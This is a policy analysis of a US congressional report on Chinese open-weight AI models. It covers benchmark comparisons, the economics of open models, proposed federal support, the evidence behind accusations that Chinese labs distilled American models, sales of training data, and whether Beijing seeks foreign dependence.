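The House Select Committee on China describes the danger as a forced choice between "expensive or proprietary" American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Companies can also choose American open-weight models, including Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines, Nemotron from the chipmaker Nvidia, and the Muse models from Meta, or Mistral Large 4 from the Paris company Mistral. Amazon compared Ergo with most of these models in its announcement. AI SWE is Amazon's private test of software work from its own businesses, DeepSWE is a public coding test, and GDPval-AA covers professional office work.

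| Model | Country | AI SWE | DeepSWE | GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 58.6 | 77.9 | 89.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | China | 44.3 | 69.5 | 87.4 |
| Ergo | US | 65.4 | 74.2 | 86.2 |
| Inkling 2 Small | US | 51.3 | 67.3 | 88.4 |
| Muse Spark Open | US | 28.1 | 56.6 | 86.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | 4.1 | 3.7 | 78.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 39.4 | 59.1 | 86.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | US | 85.3 | 71.3 | 90.8 |

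Ergo beats Kimi on all three of Amazon's private tests but loses to it on eight of the nine public tests in the announcement. Amazon says it kept the private test data out of Ergo's training, but Ergo's developers presumably knew what kind of work Amazon does, so the public tests are probably a better guide for other companies. Amazon also compared Ergo with only two Chinese models, leaving out Qwen and DeepSeek.

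The office-work scores are much closer together. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which leads Raschka's index, scored 84.4 on the office-work test, below Muse Spark Open, so the test probably no longer separates good models from very good ones. Several American models may already be good enough for drafting replies and summarising documents. The chairmen's claim that America lacks a competitive alternative is stronger for demanding software work, but Ergo has weakened it even there.

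Mistral Large 4 is an option for a company that wants a model from neither a Chinese nor an American developer. It scored well below Ergo on both coding tests in the table and slightly above it on office work.

Ergo has practical drawbacks too. It has 1.1 trillion parameters (weights), and Amazon optimised it for its own chips. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), found it "a little unclear" how easily companies would at first be able to run the model themselves. Amazon released Ergo under its own licence, so a company's lawyers will have to read the terms before the company builds a product on it. Most customers will probably find it easiest to use Ergo through Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service.

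A giant model is also a poor substitute for a small one. Chinese developers are popular partly because they offer models that run on modest machines, and a retailer sorting emails into five categories doesn't need a trillion-parameter model. American companies make smaller models too. Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, links to Meta's Muse Glimmer as an example of a model that can run on a personal device. The chairmen's ranking doesn't show whether these models are good enough to replace a small Qwen model.

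### Who pays to train a free model

Suppose a developer spends $300 million on training a model, and customers then use it for 100 trillion tokens over its useful life. To recover the training cost, the developer has to earn $3 per million tokens. If running the model costs another $1 per million, the developer must charge at least $4. It can charge that for a closed model because nobody else has the weights. If it publishes the weights, a hosting company that paid nothing for the training can charge $1.10 and take most of the customers.

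American developers have mostly sold closed models because growing that business has been very profitable. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year, based on its recent pace, and attributed its growth to coding and similar work. They also described a fear in the industry that open models could turn AI into a commodity if they stay good enough at a fraction of the price. Fireworks, which hosts Composer 2 for Anysphere, was already processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume OpenAI's API was handling at the end of March.

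A company can afford to give a model away if it earns money from something the model makes more valuable. Amazon rents out computers, and *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon is previewing a much faster version of Ergo that runs on its own chips. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who hosts a model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a similar strategy in China, where companies give away the weights and sell the products around them. Chinese developers can also draw on state support.

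The same interests seem to divide American companies over policy. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies signed an open letter in July defending open-weight AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. The division isn't perfect, since Google publishes the Gemma models and OpenAI released open weights in 2025, but neither company has published its best model.

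This dependence on other business makes the supply unreliable. Meta led the field with Llama and then let it lapse, as O'Claire complained in June. Amazon could also let Ergo lapse if it stops bringing customers to Amazon's cloud.

### The proposed American initiative

The first of the chairmen's five groups of recommendations, "Build the American Alternative", takes up about one page of the report. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story, describes two main proposals. The administration would give American companies that develop open-weight models access to federal computing resources and direct government agencies to use those companies' products. The chairmen argue that federal use would give private buyers more confidence.

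Private companies would therefore build and release the models, while taxpayers would cover part of the computing. Neither Reuters nor Bot Mutiny mentions a budget, a responsible agency or a way to choose the companies. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, gives some idea of the scale. The ATOM Project wants several American laboratories working on open models, each with at least 10,000 of the chips that train AI. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, one laboratory would need about $175 million a year:

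10,000 × 24 × 365 × $2 = $175.2 million

Computing for three laboratories would cost more than $500 million a year, and staff and data would cost extra. That is a lot for a research programme, but far less than the $5 billion the chairmen say Congress spent replacing equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

The second proposal may help developers less than it appears to. Since the weights are free, an agency could download an American model, run it on a rented server and pay the developer nothing. Federal demand would fund future models only if agencies bought hosting or support from the developers, or if the government paid the developers directly.

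The National Science Foundation and Nvidia are already funding Ai2, a non-profit research institute, to build models that are open in every respect, including their training data. Researchers can learn much more from these than from models released only as weights. But Ai2's models have been less capable than Kimi, and O'Claire noted in June that the available ones were trained on data ending in December 2024.

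Congress had taken up a related bill before the chairmen published their report. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) summarised the bill's aims as promoting the adoption of American open-source models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones. The chairmen's plan also tries to give companies better options by helping developers train better models. This matters because DoorDash's engineers are unlikely to give up a model that works well just because the government warned them about it, unless they have a comparable one to switch to.

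In August, the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

### Whether public support is worthwhile

The case for public funding is that a good open model benefits thousands of companies and researchers who never pay for it, so a developer that considers only its own revenue will release too few such models, or release them late. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance sees lower AI costs across many industries as one of the benefits of open models. If the government also wants fewer Chinese models in American products, American open models offer it a further benefit that no customer would pay Amazon to provide.

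Amazon trained Ergo, a competitive model, at its own expense and released it before the government had acted on any of the chairmen's recommendations. A subsidy could therefore end up paying for computing that one of the world's richest companies would have bought anyway. But Ergo is a single release, about three months behind Kimi, and Amazon could change its mind about releasing models. The government could reduce the waste by supporting developers that have no cloud or chip business to fund their models, and by offering computing only for models that they commit to releasing. It would also make sense to wait a few months to see how many other companies like DoorDash and Airbnb switch.

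Washington could encourage open-weight releases without paying for them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour for open weights, a rule that would protect companies from legal liability if they met certain conditions. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly warns that American rules penalising open models would leave the field to other countries. A safe harbour would ease developers' fear of lawsuits, but it would not help a developer that cannot recover its training costs.

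A more serious objection is that users can strip the safeguards out of any open model, American or Chinese, and the developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The chairmen warn about this in the case of Zhipu's GLM, whose hacking ability they consider dangerous. An open American model of equal ability would be just as available to criminals and to the Chinese military. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* describes an ongoing dispute in the United States over whether developers should be allowed to publish the weights of their most advanced models.

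Supporters can reply that criminals already have the Chinese models, so an American one that is no more capable adds little danger. That argument is persuasive for Ergo, which trails Kimi on most public tests, but it would not justify releasing an American model that was clearly ahead of every open Chinese one, because that model would give attackers new abilities. Yet developers in a programme meant to win customers back will be under pressure to produce such a model. Hedlin, who wants American leadership in open weights, asks the government to prioritise "safer" ones. The government could do this by requiring developers that use federal computing to let it test a model for dangerous abilities, with the safeguards removed, before they publish the weights.

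## The charge that Chinese models were copied from American ones

Chinese developers might be able to offer good models cheaply because American companies paid for much of the research. The chairmen argue this in their third finding (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They write that "much of" China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. There is fairly strong evidence that several Chinese developers trained on American models' answers, which they obtained through accounts they had no right to use. The evidence that this explains most of their progress is much weaker.

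### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, and then picking one. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model. How the developer does this depends on how much of the teacher's working it can see.

Suppose a teacher model is drafting the furniture retailer's apology for a late sofa. It has written "We are sorry for the", and for simplicity only three words can come next:

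| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|
| delay | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| wait | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| trouble | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A developer that can see all the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match them. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(w) is the teacher's probability for a word w and q(w) is the student's, then:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) / q(w))

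= 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.088

Training changes the student's weights to lower this number, which reaches zero only when the two columns are the same. From this one position, the student can learn that "delay" is the best choice, that "wait" is half as likely and that "trouble" is much less likely than either.

A customer who receives only the finished text sees the word "delay" and nothing else. The developer can still treat that word as the right answer and use the ordinary next-token loss:

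loss = −ln q(delay) = −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92

For a whole answer, the developer adds up the losses for all its tokens. If x is the question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, then:

loss = −Σ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This example trains the student to make "delay" more likely, but it doesn't show how likely "wait" is compared with "trouble". If the developer asked the same question many times, the teacher would write "wait" in about 30 percent of its replies, and the student's probabilities would gradually approach the teacher's. Training on text can therefore teach the same thing in principle, but it takes many more examples.

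Customers of a closed model can usually use only this second method, because the developer's service returns just text and, at most, the probabilities of a few leading candidates for the next token. Even with the full list, a competitor whose own model splits text into different tokens would have trouble matching the two models' probabilities.

Distilling a model is different from stealing its weights. Someone who stole Claude's weights could run Claude itself, given enough computers. A company that distils Claude gets a large collection of questions and answers, but still needs a capable base model, chips and a training method of its own, and it ends up with a different set of weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged in April that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times.

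Distillation is also common and often harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Fortune (2026) asked where misconduct ends and standard industry practice begins. The American developers distinguish the two mainly by permission. Their terms of service forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

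### The disclosures of February 2026

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. In the passage quoted by Defense One (2026), OpenAI said more cautiously that it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts" at distillation by DeepSeek, including through new methods of hiding it.

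Eleven days later, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so no single account had to look unusual. The three companies had bought access through resellers that spread the requests over many accounts.

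The three companies' shares were very unequal:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, images |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about one percent of the total. In some of its requests, it had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A model trained this way learns from its own attempts rather than by imitating Claude's answers. DeepSeek also asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers, and to write versions of politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship.

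Anthropic said it had identified each company "with high confidence" from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, other companies' observations. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and others led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Anthropic caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still training a model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

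These are specific claims that the companies could try to refute. But Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check them.

The figure of 16 million exchanges comes from Anthropic and covers only Claude. But in their April letter to Anysphere, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China attributed it to disclosures by several American developers and described the exchanges as being with "American AI systems". The total for all American models is presumably higher, because Google and xAI had made similar accusations, according to Mahmood's written testimony for an April hearing of the Select Committee.

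### The government's accusations

Kratsios made the charge on behalf of the US government on 23 April, in a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies. He wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. He named no companies, but a State Department cable soon accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, as reported in TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) described the culprits as "China-backed", which is a stronger claim than Kratsios's because a company can be based in China without acting for the Chinese government.

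The NSA, CISA and FBI gave the fullest official account on 8 September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu to the list of accused developers, bringing the total to six. They alleged that the six had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory gives only limited support to the chairmen's separate claim about a strategy run from Beijing, because being aware of the campaigns is much less than directing them.

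The agencies also wrote that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o, and Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. They said that MiniMax used Claude and Gemini to improve its M2 model, that StepFun used Claude and GPT for Step 4, and that Zhipu had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude by mid-2026.

Two of these accusations concern model families in the chairmen's case studies. The agencies date Alibaba's distillation to late 2025 and say it improved skills including customer-service dialogue, which Airbnb uses Qwen for. But Airbnb's chief executive was already praising Qwen in October 2025, so the earliest versions of Airbnb's assistant probably benefited little from that distillation. The agencies do not name Kimi K2.5, the base model for Composer 2.

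### How much text this is

The volume of data is small beside the amount that developers use to train a model from scratch. Assume that each exchange with Claude contained 2,000 tokens:

16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the base model for R1, gives 14.8 trillion tokens for pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. At 2,000 tokens each, the three companies' exchanges would total about 0.2 percent of that. DeepSeek's own 150,000 exchanges would total 300 million tokens, or 0.002 percent. Coding sessions can be much longer, but even if the average were ten times higher, the three companies' total would be only about 2 percent.

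These percentages may understate the data's importance, because developers would not use it mainly for pre-training. After pre-training, a model has absorbed a lot of knowledge but applies it poorly. If asked to fix a bug, it may continue the file with more buggy code. Developers then train it on worked examples and reward it for success, so that it learns to plan, check its work and use tools. Good examples are expensive to write by hand, and a few can have a large effect.

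Academic work gives an idea of how few examples one model needs to learn from another. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. The share of problems it solved on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 27 percent to 50 percent, or to 57 percent when they also made it think for longer. Qwen already had most of the knowledge it needed, and the examples taught it how to use that knowledge.

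DeepSeek has published similar results from distilling its own model. It used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning from R1, to train smaller Qwen and Llama models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 73 percent on the same competition, while one that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47 percent. By that standard, the 16 million exchanges with Claude were more than enough to improve a model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have helped too, especially if it chose them well.

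Distillation can also save a developer many failed experiments, a benefit that a comparison of token counts doesn't measure. If Claude's answers show that a certain way of breaking up a coding task works, the developer doesn't need to discover it.

### Whether distillation was the "critical core"

The accusers disagree about how much Chinese developers' progress depends on distillation. Anthropic wrote that their advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI went further, calling distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development and not just a supplement to it. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak because the companies' effort shows that they valued the American models' answers, not how good their own models would have been without them.

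The list of American models that DeepSeek allegedly used has a more obvious problem. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Most of the American models on the list did not yet exist:

| Period | American models on the list, by release date | DeepSeek's releases |
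|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | V3, R1 |
| February to May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 | updated V3 (March), updated R1 (May) |
| July to August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 (August) |
| September to December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2 (trial version in September, final version in December) |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" because OpenAI released no models with those names. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025. If so, three of the twelve models could have contributed to the original V3 and R1. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period the agencies gave.

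The agencies probably used "R1 and V3" as names for whole families, including the updates, and gave the wrong end date. They seem to have done the same with MiniMax, whose M2 came out in October 2025, about three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro, one of the models it was allegedly copied from. If so, the accusation remains plausible for DeepSeek's later versions but has little support for the original R1, released in January 2025. R1's main strength was reasoning, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were not reasoning models. OpenAI's o1, the leading American reasoning model at that time, is not on the list.

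The list for Moonshot has smaller signs of carelessness. It includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for one Google model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025 under a permissive licence. Moonshot could have legally downloaded it, run it on its own computers and seen every probability the model produced.

The claim about Kimi K3 is more consistent with the dates. By Raschka's count of days, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Kimi K3 was causing alarm in Washington by mid-July. Five or six weeks is too short to build a model of that size from scratch but long enough to add new examples late in training. Fable 5 could therefore have improved K3, but most of the work on K3 must have come before Fable 5's release.

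The strongest outside evidence on R1 comes from the peer review of DeepSeek's paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model would have contained some AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told *Nature* that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the method suggested it worked well enough without such copying. This supports DeepSeek's account of R1, but is not evidence about what the company did with Claude afterwards.

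Mahmood reads DeepSeek's paper differently, treating R1 as the first widely publicised distillation attack and noting that DeepSeek described using "external data" to improve it. External data could mean many things besides an American model's answers. V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, and this popular piece of evidence is similarly ambiguous. DeepSeek might have trained V3 on answers it collected from ChatGPT, or on web pages where other people had posted them.

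Some of the techniques that make Chinese models cheap could not have been copied from Claude's replies. Before it released R1, DeepSeek published a way to shrink the memory a model needs for long texts and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less computing power. A closed model's answers don't reveal its internal design, so an imitator has to work out its own. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* describes computing power as arguably the most important factor in AI progress, and the Select Committee seems to take it seriously. Days before the joint report came out, the committee released a separate investigation alleging that China obtains advanced chips through smuggling networks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026). If smuggled chips account for some of China's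 progress, distillation accounts for less of it.

The gap between American and Chinese models also doesn't show whether the Chinese ones were copied. On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In December, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the leading American models. Companies that relied on copying would trail, but so would companies that did their own research with fewer chips. And a model trained to imitate another can overtake it on some tasks if it is trained further by trial and error.

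A proper test would train the same model twice, with and without the American models' answers, and compare the results. Only the Chinese developers could easily do this for their own models, and they have little reason to publish the outcome. No independent researcher appears to have done anything close to it. For now, the evidence reasonably supports the claim that these answers account for "a significant part" of some recent improvements in coding and tool use, but it does not support the stronger description "critical core".

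### China's replies and the American witnesses

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the September advisory, but the Chinese government rejected its claims. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry also called the claims groundless, but it mostly defended distillation. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, the ministry's spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers around the world use, including American ones.

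That defence doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. The ministry had also claimed in July that many American companies distil Chinese models. Many probably do, but DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly allows it, whereas Anthropic forbids it. The accusation of a double standard is stronger when it concerns the text that American companies trained their models on. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That doesn't excuse the fake accounts, but it makes it harder to justify outrage when others use the company's work.

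Chen and Li also complain that the advisory offered no evidence. It does contain dates, model names and a description of methods, but nothing that an outsider could check, such as account records or examples of the copied answers in a Chinese company's training data.

The American developers are best placed to provide evidence because they have the records of who used Claude or GPT. But they also compete with the companies they accuse, and a rule against Kimi might bring back customers who had left Claude. Anthropic also used its disclosure to argue for American limits on chip exports, which it already supported. It wrote that people wrongly see Chinese progress as proof that these limits have failed, and that distillation strengthens the case for them.

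This interest gives readers a reason to separate Anthropic's claims about the requests it received from its claims about their effect on Kimi. Anthropic is well placed to know that thousands of accounts sent similar requests and that some led back to Moonshot staff, and it would risk its reputation by inventing that. It has no special knowledge of what happened inside Moonshot afterwards. How much the answers improved Kimi is therefore partly guesswork, and a large effect would suit both Anthropic's commercial interest and its policy position.

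The government's statements add less confirmation than they appear to. The chairmen's foreword credits "federal investigations" with finding the fraud, and the NSA may well have its own intelligence. But some of the agencies' material probably came from the same American companies. If so, the February disclosures, the April memorandum, the September advisory and the chairmen's third finding all rest partly on the same records.

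### Training data bought from American firms

The second half of the third finding concerns the open and apparently legal trade in training material, which AI developers hire data-labelling firms to produce. These firms are named for work such as marking the cars in a photograph, but they now pay lawyers, doctors and programmers to write difficult questions, example answers and grading criteria. They also build simulated workplaces for training models on tasks such as processing refunds in a copy of a shop's software.

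The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate reported in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). The total covers all kinds of labelling, and there is no separate estimate for the simulated workplaces.

The sum is very large compared with what the copied answers would have cost. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, the 32 billion tokens from Claude would come to $320,000:

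32,000 million tokens × $10 per million = $320,000

The labelling trade would be worth more than 1,500 times as much each year as Claude's answers. Price is a poor guide to the answers' value, since they sell for far less than Anthropic spent making Claude able to give them. Even so, companies that could get everything they needed from a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of Claude's answers would have little reason to spend half a billion dollars on human experts. This weakens the "critical core" claim but supports the chairmen's broader point that Chinese models draw on American expertise.

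Selling this data may also reveal what American developers are working on. Some of the firms that serve Chinese companies also supply OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. If OpenAI orders 10,000 exercises in tax accounting, its supplier learns what OpenAI thinks its next model needs. Even if the supplier never resells those exercises, it can offer similar ones to a Chinese customer. *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026) makes this argument on behalf of Scale AI, a large labelling firm. Scale says it has long refused to sell data to Chinese developers, and it would gain if the government forced its competitors to do the same.

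Some of those competitors could stop without losing much revenue. China provided only about 2 percent of one firm's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), summarising a *New York Post* story. Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican, warned such firms that they would have to give up their Chinese customers if they wanted American government contracts. Chinese developers could respond by hiring experts directly or buying from firms elsewhere. They would find specialists in American law or American business software harder to replace than people who can solve mathematics problems.

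*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that the government could stop these sales under existing law. Dagher complained in September that policymakers had focused on chips and ignored data suppliers. According to Fenkell, the chairmen have since recommended that Congress examine the sales, a much milder step than banning them.

### Penalties for extraction

The chairmen's fourth group of recommendations, "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", takes up about one page of the report. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced a bill with the same purpose, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, on 22 April. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the bill, which would require the government to assess extraction campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow it to impose sanctions on them.

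The assessments might be the most useful part of the bill, especially if the government examined how much distillation had improved Chinese models and published what it could. A public list would also give the accused companies specific charges to answer.

It is less clear that sanctions would stop the practice. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. But the agencies accuse Zhipu of taking billions of tokens from American models by mid-2026. A developer that sells little in the United States and already gets access to American models through resellers has little American business to lose. Alibaba has far more to lose because it trades internationally and lists its shares in New York.

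The resellers may be easier to deter. They need bank accounts, payment services and a steady supply of customers, and some operate outside China. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) argues that Washington already has the tools to go after them. Closing one reseller would achieve little, since Anthropic found that a new account quickly replaced each one it banned. But raising the risk for all of them would make answers from American models more expensive and less reliable for every Chinese developer.

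American developers can also act against distillers directly. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to detect suspicious patterns, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. But if a developer mistook an honest customer for a distiller, it would be selling that customer deliberately worse answers without telling them.

Penalties could also affect American users of Chinese models. China's commerce ministry has promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States uses distillation as a reason to act against Chinese companies. Sanctions on Moonshot could also make it illegal for an American company to pay it, which might affect Anysphere or its host if their partnership with Moonshot involves fees. Based on their own accounts, Airbnb and DoorDash have no payments that sanctions would stop.

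## Whether Beijing is seeking foreign dependence

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu let anyone download their models for free, although a developer still has to pay for chips, engineers and electricity even if it copies some of its training examples from an American model. In their fourth finding, the chairmen attribute the free releases to "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", backed by state policy and capital. The Chinese government does deliberately support open-weight models and wants foreigners to use them. But there is much less public evidence that it is trying to make American companies dependent, and the developers had commercial reasons to publish their weights before the government had a detailed plan for them to follow.

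### "Addicted" and "dependent"

In its headline, the House Select Committee on China accused China of trying to get US companies "addicted". Proving this would require evidence that China is targeting US companies and intends to make them dependent. An order to win American customers at a loss would count, as would an official paper on how China could later exploit their reliance.

The fourth finding is easier to support, because "global dependence" could mean dependence by a ministry in Malaysia rather than by DoorDash, and a government's strategy can be to encourage what companies already do. The chairmen would still have to show that officials want foreigners to depend on Chinese models, not just that they want the models to be popular. It is hard to tell which from the government's behaviour, because a government with either aim would start by making the models good, cheap and easy to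 get.

The comparison with addiction also fits downloaded models poorly. A drug dealer makes money because customers have to come back, but Airbnb already has its copies of Qwen and would need Alibaba again only for a newer version.

### The State Council's directive

In the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen write that the State Council, China's cabinet, has "explicitly directed" the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They do not name the document there, but it is very probably the "AI+" action plan of August 2025.

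Most of that plan is about using AI inside China, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. It sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. In one paragraph on open source, the government instructs officials to support open-source communities, encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to them, and calls for open-source projects and tools with international influence. Chinese planning documents often use that phrase, including for science centres and academic journals. The chairmen are right that the government gave this instruction, but a project can be influential abroad without anyone depending on it.

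Other official statements confirm that the support is deliberate. *Surrounding American AI from the South* (Colville, 2026) reports that China's new five-year plan promotes open source. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", although The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that he also warned about AI's advance in the same speech.

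Chinese officials have been clearer about wanting China to stop depending on others. In April 2025, Xi called for an "independent and controllable" AI ecosystem, according to MERICS (2025), a German research institute that studies China. The chairmen's side has also described Beijing's aim this way. *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), which the House Select Committee on China released in April 2026, quoted the committee's finding that Beijing wants control of "the full AI stack" and is pursuing "autonomy".

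The best evidence that Xi wants China to be self-reliant and other countries to depend on it is a 2020 speech, which the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* published that year. He said China should make international supply chains more dependent on it, so that it could deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies and retaliate if they did. China used this kind of power in 2025, when it restricted exports of rare earths that American manufacturers needed. The speech makes the chairmen's suspicion reasonable, but Xi was talking about industrial supply chains, in which factories need regular deliveries of parts such as magnets. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it without further supplies from China.

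### The researchers at a state academy

The most damaging words in the foreword are two phrases the chairmen quote from researchers at a Chinese state academy, "low-cost technology exports" and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen say the aim of combining the two is lasting dependence on Chinese technology. That is their own wording, and it may be a fair summary of the original or an interpretation of it. Chinese businesses, like American ones, commonly use "stickiness" to mean users' tendency to stay with a product.

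The foreword names neither the researchers nor the academy. China has several state academies, which employ thousands of researchers. These researchers study policy, comment on it and advise the government, but they do not set it. Two March 2025 articles in the bulletin of one academy, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, give an idea of how such researchers write about open source, though neither contains the quoted phrases.

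Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) complained in *Suggestions on building China's artificial intelligence open source innovation ecosystem* that China had no specific plan combining AI with open source. They were worried about China's own dependence on American-run sites such as GitHub, which had previously restricted developers in Iran and Syria, and Hugging Face. The researchers also recommended a system for evaluating and rewarding open-source contributions, and the State Council included one in its plan five months later. Academy researchers' ideas can therefore become policy, or reflect what officials are already considering, so the chairmen have some reason to quote them.

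In the other article, *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*, Wu (2025) treated open source mainly as a fast way to gain users. Wu argued that users make software valuable by testing it, improving it and attracting more users, an argument that an American start-up founder could also have made.

Some Chinese experts outside the academies are more openly ambitious. In June 2025 Liu, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, urged China in *China's AI Gambit* to export products with its open-source standards built in, so that adopting the product would mean adopting the standard. Liu took the idea from the way America spread the internet's basic protocols. A year later Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, called a similar approach "using technology to carry rules" (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Zhang expected countries that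 adopt Chinese models to also accept Chinese technical standards and governance norms.

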